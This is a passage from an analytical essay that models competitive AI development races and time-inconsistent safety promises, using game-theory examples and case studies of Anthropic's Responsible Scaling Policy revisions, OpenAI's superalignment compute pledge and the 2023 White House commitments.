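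*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

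They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that three firms have equal chances of reaching AGI first. There is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each firm loses 100, and otherwise the winner gains 80. Each firm's expected payoff from racing is 80/6 − 50, or about −37. A firm that withdraws gives up its chance of the prize but still faces the catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −50 if the other two carry on just as dangerously. Each firm therefore does better by racing than by withdrawing, even though all three would prefer that nobody raced.

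A company in this position could sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita draws the same conclusion about companies that call for common rules. But this behaviour doesn't prove that a company is sincere, because an established company might also support rules that keep new rivals out.

The number of firms also determines whether more resources make AI safer. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the chance of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few firms, extra resources can go toward safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could make disaster more likely in a concentrated industry. They think mergers, a cautious public project, or one firm's credible commitment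 to go slower could help in some circumstances. They expect such a commitment to lead competitors to slow down too, which is more optimistic than Gan's result, where a competitor's response depends on the size of the prize.

### Firms that respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g, which is between 0 and the full development speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard λ of a disaster that ends all their profits.

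A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Suppose α is 30 percent and β is 20 percent for each year of full-speed development, and safety advances half as fast as development can, so g = 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by α − β, or 10 percent a year. If both slow down to stay exactly at the threshold, profits grow by 5 percent a year, but there is no danger.

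For a firm that currently earns 1 a year and discounts at rate r, the present value of joint pacing is

1 / (r − g(α − β))

If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the value of joint racing is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

The discount rate appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

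In the example, the firms do better by pacing together if the hazard is at least 5 percent a year, no matter how patient they are. This holds as long as r exceeds α − β, a condition Fudenberg and Koh impose to keep the values finite.

If a firm's rival will race regardless, going at full speed instead of pacing raises the firm's own profit growth by (1 − g)α, or 15 percentage points a year. Slowing down would not recover the losses caused by the rival's speed. A leader in this position therefore keeps racing until the hazard exceeds 15 percent. This threshold does not depend on the discount rate either.

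Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The two limits divide the possible hazards into three regions. The table compares the value of racing with the value of pacing at two discount rates, using one example from each region.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Racing, r = 12% | Pacing, r = 12% | Racing, r = 30% | Pacing, r = 30% | Possible equilibria |
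|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.7 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | Racing |
| 8% | 10.0 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4.5 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 4 percent, even two patient firms that trusted each other completely would choose to race. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, so an agreement between them would not protect the public. Someone would have to make them count the harm to other people, for example through liability.

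At a discount rate of 8 percent, both firms prefer pacing but may still end up racing. Each races because it expects the other to, and neither can change that expectation by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, a leader who slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. With the same discount rate and danger, two firms that trusted each other would pace, so an agreement that led each to expect pacing from the other could end the race.

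At 20 percent, the danger is great enough that a leader at the threshold would rather pace for a while, even against a rival that always races, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

### Where patience still matters

The discount rate cancels because the hazard in the example is constant. A more realistic assumption is that the hazard grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety. The worst years of a race then come late, and an impatient firm gives them little weight. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this case a lower discount rate widens the range of conditions under which pacing is possible and narrows the range under which perpetual racing is.

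Even with a constant hazard, more patient firms would accept a longer pause, provided each expected the other to pause as well. Suppose the two firms are level with each other but already above the safety threshold, with a hazard of 8 percent. They can pause until safety catches up, but during the pause their profits stop growing and they remain in danger. With the numbers above, a pause is worthwhile if it lasts no more than 3.1 years at a discount rate of 12 percent, or 1.0 year at 30 percent.

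Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the example fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. Developers in Gan's model instead respond to better safety research by racing harder, because they never adjust their speed to what the others have done and safety research lowers the danger at every speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety raises the speed at which firms can develop without any danger. Which effect is stronger in practice probably depends on whether anyone can identify a safe speed and check that others are keeping to it.

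### Hidden progress

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice at once that a company has broken an agreement to pace development. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Each firm sees its rival's progress only at deployment. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too.

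When the hazard is in the middle range, firms can sustain joint pacing only if the lag is short enough, and impatient firms need a shorter lag. At a hazard of 8 percent, the firms in the example can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 4.3 years if they discount at 12 percent, but only up to 1.4 years if they discount at 30 percent. Impatient firms are more tempted to cheat because the profits from cheating come before the losses from the race that follows. Frequent inspection shortens the lag, so it can make up for some impatience. When the hazard is below the middle range, firms prefer to race however short the lag is. When the hazard is well above that range, they can sustain pacing with any lag.

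The example's lags depend on invented growth rates, and faster growth in profits would shorten them. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an AI system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. This assumption leaves out accidents during training or internal use, so hidden progress could be more dangerous than their analysis implies.

They conclude that firms should reveal internal progress, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. In the 2016 model, a team that learns it is slightly behind can only respond by taking less care, since everyone chooses once. When firms meet repeatedly, they can use the same information to detect a breach and respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Openness is therefore more likely to help if developers already have an agreement to enforce, because without one, learning that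 a rival is close may just make them hurry.

### When the prize is close

The time until the prize arrives can change developers' behaviour even if their discount rates stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) models teams that either follow safety precautions or ignore them and move s times as fast. Teams that ignore the precautions lose everything with probability p.

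If the prize is near and large, two careless teams collect it s times as fast as two careful ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would both do better by taking care if

p > 1 − 1/s

When careful and careless teams compete and the more successful behaviour spreads, however, care wins out only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

A careless team that competes against a careful one wins the whole prize instead of sharing it, so carelessness can spread even when it hurts both teams. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk from carelessness is between 33 and 78 percent.

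When the prize is very distant, teams care mainly about the income from their products along the way, and they may take more precautions than would be best for everyone if the risk is low. Believing that AGI is close can therefore make a careful industry careless, even if nobody becomes less patient. Cimpeanu and colleagues also find that teams are less careless when some have many more competitors and connections than others, so carelessness is probably worst among equal rivals.

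### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other person. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

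Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk.

These rules give each player a strong incentive to take slightly more risk than the other. In a game of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them switches to Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and ends with 110.4, while the other gets 8.6. Even in the 90 percent group, the player who switches has only a 10 percent risk of losing the 110.4, so switching earns about 99 on average.

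Participants chose Unsafe often in all three groups. In the main analysis, which covers 338 people and their decisions from the second round on, the share was 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice among six gambles, would be related to behaviour in the race, and that prediction failed too. They added the 10 percent group only after seeing earlier results, so its higher share is weaker evidence than a result predicted in advance.

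The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned comparisons had failed. The clearest finding is that people tended to copy their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This copying resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other player to do. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

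The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, they were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this too could easily have been chance. The rules may also explain part of any real effect. Only winners could lose their earnings, so a player who was far behind risked little by choosing Unsafe again.

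Copying doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's either, since both were reacting to everything that had happened in the game so far. An Unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm rivals and the public as well. Because every participant had a rival throughout, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher immediate pay for Unsafe choices. A comparison group who played alone for the same rewards would help separate the two.

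## Why a promise is dropped when it falls due

A developer may promise a pause and then refuse to carry it out. Economists have described three ways such a reversal can happen, and only one requires anyone to be biased towards the present, though any of them can look like a loss of patience.

Ordinary impatience does not produce a reversal. Suppose that a pause would cost a developer 10 next year and bring it 14 the year after. With a constant discount factor δ per year, the developer values the pause today at

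δ × (−10 + 14δ)

When the pause falls due, it is worth −10 + 14δ. Because δ is positive, this value always has the same sign as the pause's value today. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 values the pause at 2.3 today and 2.6 when it falls due, so it makes the promise and keeps it. A developer with a factor of 0.6 values it at −1.0 today and −1.6 when it falls due, so it won't promise unless it receives something else in return.

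### Extra weight on the present

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Robert Strotz showed that people who discount a date by its distance from the present will generally abandon their own plans unless their discount rate is constant. David Laibson popularised a simple way to write such preferences in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997):

value = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

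Here u₀ is the value of what happens now, u₁ is the value of what happens next year, and so on. Present bias means that β is below 1, which shrinks all later values by the same proportion.

Suppose a developer has a β of 0.6 and no other discounting. A year before the pause is due, its cost and benefit both lie in the future, so the developer values the pause at 0.6 × (−10 + 14) = +2.4 and promises it. When the pause falls due, the cost counts in full but the benefit is still discounted, so the pause is worth −10 + 0.6 × 14 = −1.6. The developer refuses, although it has learned nothing new and still uses the same formula.

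If a pause costs 10, this developer will promise it when the yield is above 10, but will keep the promise only when the yield is above 10/0.6, or about 16.7. Present bias therefore makes the developer break only its promises of pauses that yield between 10 and about 16.7.

On the day it refuses, the developer still values a pause that starts a year later at +2.4. It will therefore tend to postpone the pause, and to postpone it again the following year. A developer that foresees this should want to bind itself today, because doing so is worth 2.4 to it. Laibson used the same reasoning to explain why people put savings where they can't easily withdraw them. A company that is always short of cash can behave similarly without any psychological bias, since money this year is always more useful to it than money next year.

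### Directors who never change their minds

A board can reverse its own decision even if every director discounts at a constant rate. Suppose two directors have equal influence, one with a discount factor of 0.5 per period and the other with 0.9. On average, they value a unit received one, two or three periods from now at 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 respectively. The board considers a pause that loses 10 units and brings a benefit of 13.5 units one period later.

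| When the board decides | Director with factor 0.5 | Director with factor 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period before the pause | −1.63 | +1.94 | +0.16 |
| When the pause falls due | −3.25 | +2.15 | −0.55 |

On both dates, the less patient director opposes the pause and the more patient one supports it. One period ahead, the less patient director gives the matter little weight and resists little. By the due date, that director's objection has doubled in strength, while the other's support has grown by only a ninth.

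The earlier the board decides on a pause, the smaller the benefit it will accept in return. If the pause causes a loss of 10, the benefit must be at least 11.9 when the board decides three periods ahead, 13.2 when it decides one period ahead, and 14.3 when it decides on the due date. The board never promises this pause if the more patient director has less than 46 percent of the influence, and it both makes and keeps the promise if that director has more than 60 percent.

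Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that when members of a group differ in patience, any efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. In their earlier laboratory study, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), about three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

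The example assumes that directors bargain, so that strong feelings count for more than weak ones. If a board takes a simple vote on one yes-or-no proposal, each director votes the same way on both dates and the majority doesn't change.

### Promises that have already paid off

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can break its promises even if it is patient and shares the public's goals. For example, a government offers patents to encourage inventors. Once an invention exists, the patent is no longer needed to encourage it, and the public would gain if the government let others copy the invention freely.

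A promise to pause can work the same way. Suppose the promise earns a developer trust, which immediately brings recruits and lighter regulation worth 5. The developer loses 10 by pausing next year and later gains only 7 from the pause, because rivals will not pause. Without discounting, the promise is worth 5 − 10 + 7 = +2 on the day the developer makes it. When the pause falls due, the developer already has the 5, and the pause is worth −3. The developer keeps its promise only if it would lose more than 3 in trust by breaking it.

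A developer may also drop a promise because its rivals don't act as it expected. Suppose a pause would yield 12 if rivals joined in. A developer that expects them to join values the pause at +2, even with no reward for promising. If they carry on, the yield falls to 7 and the pause is again worth −3. An outsider sees the same promise and the same refusal whether the developer promised to gain trust or because it expected rivals to pause too. But the developer that wanted trust knew it would later want to break its word, while the other misjudged its rivals and would have been protected by a commitment conditional on their pausing.

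Kydland and Prescott also assumed that the public can work out what the government will do later. If recruits and regulators see that a developer will have no reason to keep a promise, they should put little trust in that promise from the start. A developer can be rewarded for an empty promise only by people who overestimate how binding it is.

The table lists what an outsider might look for.

| Evidence | Present bias | Directors with unequal patience | Changed incentives |
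|---|---|---|---|
| View of a pause that is still far off | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable only if the new incentives allow it |
| Time of the reversal | When the cost becomes immediate | When the cost becomes immediate | When the reward is secure or circumstances change |
| Individual directors' views | They change | They stay the same | They may change |
| Effect of rivals agreeing to pause too | None on the bias | None on the disagreement | Restores the promise if rivals were the reason |

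### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic promised to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy and later withdrew the promise. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for a level. It thought the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant within a year or two.

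The 2023 policy left Anthropic very little room to use rivals' conduct as an excuse. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

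Anthropic had also reserved the right to rewrite the policy. Version 1.0 provided for periodic updates, including "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures". Read strictly, the policy required Anthropic either to pause or to change it first.

| Version | Date | Main change relevant to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if safeguards fall behind |
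| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the duty to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the general pause commitment with plans, reports and conditional commitments |
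| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research |

Version 2.0 let Anthropic use rivals' conduct as an excuse much more broadly. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

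The same update relaxed a smaller promise that Anthropic had just failed to keep. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

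Some changes came shortly before an obligation would have applied. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained ASL-3 models. It dropped that promise at the end of March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. That same month, it excluded some insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop, explaining that the threats behind ASL-3 didn't call for protection against them. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer that wanted to make the coming obligations easier to meet would have made the same changes.

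### What version 3.0 replaced the pause with

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits on its own to maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. But of its recommendations for the industry, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

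Two kinds of public document are meant to fill the gap. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists safety goals it calls ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress towards them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company has to assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify that danger.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. First, if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay as needed to match them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a similar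 cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't keep up. Under version 3, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, version 3 therefore favours continuing, where version 2 favoured caution.

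The two commitments to delay also depend on a threshold that Anthropic can revise. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that the second test isn't met if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. The company explains that it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which has proved hard to define. The clarification still means that the company would have to delay in fewer situations.

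### The case for dropping the promise

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

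The last reason shows how long a pause might have been, but not that Anthropic was unable to keep its word. The 2023 commitment required Anthropic to stop in exactly this situation, when safeguards were out of reach. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges this in a post under his own name, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He saw no plausible way to achieve such security in the time available except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the business so severely that it would amount to a pause. He did not think Anthropic should do either.

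His main argument is that a company can't know years ahead which rigid rules will turn out to be good. He thinks the old policy worked well where the target was ambitious but achievable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, departments with quite different priorities had to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. But the higher standards were so far out of reach that they distorted planning.

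In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that people who don't want to be bound can always say they might regret a commitment. He expects public goals to motivate Anthropic less than the prospect of having to stop. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

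Anthropic's broader argument is that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In Gan's model of three developers, by contrast, a developer that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. But the developers in Gan's model are equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being more reckless and on its own research making a difference, neither of which outsiders can easily verify.

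One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes raised a different objection to the argument about politics, saying that political will partly depends on what developers tell the public, and that Amodei had spent years dismissing the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund similarly think that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown seven months after the rewrite.

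### The incentive not to see a threshold

Williams and Freund report another of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed it. The promise could therefore make the public record of the danger less accurate.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a company would lose 30 by treating a dangerous model as safe, and that it is only partly sure whether the model is dangerous. It should declare that the model has crossed the threshold if

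probability that the model is dangerous × 30 > cost of declaring

The company should declare at any probability above 10 percent if declaring means adding filters that cost 3, but only above 80 percent if it means a pause that costs 24. Between those levels, the company has a financial reason to describe the same evidence differently depending on what a declaration would require it to do.

Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this pattern. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them, and it later described their cost as reasonable. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would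 have had to show how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and left only a higher one. However, Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what it would have had to show if the threshold had been crossed. The sequence doesn't prove that the prospect of this obligation influenced Anthropic's judgment.

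Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and invoked version 2's escape clause when the time came. It would then have had to claim that its models added little to the risk created by others, and it would have had a reason to claim this even if it was false. They prefer that the company drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but the new reports and goals changed their minds.

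The new arrangement leaves part of this problem in place. Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and deciding that it is can still oblige the company to delay. Anthropic also sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress. Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Giving an independent body the power to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would remove the company's incentive to misjudge the model, whether the response was a pause or something milder.

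### People who had relied on the promise

Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic quoted on thezvi, says that its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka says that staff used the policy to answer his complaint that Anthropic was speeding up AI development. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger replies that he meant only that the document set out where the lines were, and that he never claimed they would not move.

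Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accuses Anthropic of using the promise to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. He also says the company used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thinks it may have helped Anthropic raise money from safety-minded investors, but has not been able to confirm this. In Kydland and Prescott's account, a promiser gets these benefits before it has to keep the promise.

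Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, partly concedes the point. He agrees that the company and many of its staff presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much firmer than they turned out to be, and he calls this "pretty poor judgement", including his own. He accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment, though he thinks earlier talk of not pushing the frontier of AI mattered more. On regulation, he replies that the aim was to test rules that governments could later adopt. California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes, though none of these laws obliged the company to keep the pause commitment.

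Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals did not adopt similar commitments. He acknowledges that it was still "easy to get the impression" of a binding promise. His defence is stronger for version 2.0 and later, which contained the broad escape clause, than for the 2023 policy, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency.

Habryka agrees that dropping the old policy was right. He thinks it was unworkable from the start and wants the company held responsible for having made the promise. He thus separates whether to pause from whether a company should face consequences for breaking its word. In the earlier example, a developer keeps an unprofitable promise only if the trust it would lose by breaking it is worth more than 3. Mowshowitz points out that the anger at Anthropic was part of that loss. Karnofsky would prefer people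 to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. If everyone did that, companies would lose less trust by breaking future promises, and would find it harder to make promises that others believed.

### Which route fits Anthropic

Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". That would fit present bias, but Anthropic made its main change before its promises had fully fallen due. Karnofsky began to argue for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. When it did, he did not believe that the company's current models posed a high catastrophic risk, and its leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The promises were already a burden, however, because staff were having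 to plan for security standards they thought unattainable.

A stronger reason to doubt present bias is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause instead of postponing the pause. A present-biased developer dislikes pausing now but still likes the idea of pausing later. Karnofsky wrote that unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea. Present bias could still produce this result if a developer knew it would break its promise and withdrew it early to limit the damage to its reputation.

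The example of the two directors can't be tested against the public record. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody outside the company knows how the directors differed or how patient they are. Influence within the company did change. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and several critics accept that he had always seen such policies as less binding than many of his colleagues did. A change in who shaped the policy may therefore partly explain the reversal, even if no one became less patient.

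Changed incentives best fit Anthropic's decision to drop its promise. The reasons it gave concern rivals and governments, and the commitments it kept follow the same logic. It still promises to delay when it is far ahead or when all its strongest competitors are careful, the situations in which a delay would least weaken its competitive position. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

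Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, and its original policy mentioned the danger of a "race to the bottom". Its expectations about governments changed more than the competition did. It had expected them to step in before the most expensive safeguards fell due. Karnofsky recalls that the first such policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. On this reading, Anthropic made an unconditional promise based on a forecast of government action, and should have made the promise explicitly conditional on that action.

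The less flattering reading is that the promise had already brought in all the staff and goodwill it would, so Anthropic had less reason to keep it. Thomas's concessions support part of this. The two readings are compatible, and the public evidence can't show how much each contributed. To judge that, we would need to know what Anthropic's leaders privately expected in 2023. If they already believed they would never pause alone, they made the promise for its immediate rewards.

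The conditional commitments don't prove that Anthropic is patient either, because they place little burden on it until they require a delay. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right. If it were published, outsiders could compare it with the company's later decisions. The most informative test would come if Anthropic had a highly capable model and a clear lead. If it then refused to delay, or rewrote the threshold shortly beforehand, competition would be a much weaker excuse than it was in February 2026.

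## How delayed commitments have been kept so far

Anthropic's pause pledge is one of several safety promises from 2023 and later that have now fallen due, at least in part. To judge whether such a promise influenced a developer, an outsider needs to know what the developer promised, when it had to deliver, what it would have to give up to do so, and whether anyone else could check that it had delivered. A developer that keeps a promise requiring little sacrifice may only be doing what it would have done anyway.

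### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of its 2023 compute on safety research by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the "superalignment" team that was to do the work.

The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never came close to receiving the promised 20 percent of compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both heads resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark Fortune (2024) quoted that summer, when more safety researchers left. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

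The size of the shortfall depends on how one reads the promise. A source cited by Quartz said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years or 5 percent a year. A share of 1 to 2 percent is 5 to 10 percent of the promised amount on the first reading and 20 to 40 percent on the second. The shortfall is smaller still if the New Yorker's figures refer to all of OpenAI's compute, which was growing. Once the company had twice as much compute as in July 2023, 2 percent of the total would equal 4 percent of what it had then.

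OpenAI also disputes that the compute was meant only for the superalignment team. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it said it had meant safety research across the company. If so, evidence about that team can't prove a breach. Proof would require the company-wide figure, which only OpenAI has.

The promise also becomes easier to keep over time. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would shrink from 20 percent of the total to 1.25 percent after four years. According to the sources, OpenAI refused to provide the chips in the first year, when they were hardest to give up. If a promise leaves the timing open, a developer that is impatient or afraid of a rival has a reason to deliver late.

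### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and research risks to society. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The promises applied at once, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues.

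Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, worded as in the original text, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what it promised, and otherwise none. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole group settled the disagreements.

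The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the second group averaged 45. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
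| Establish or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

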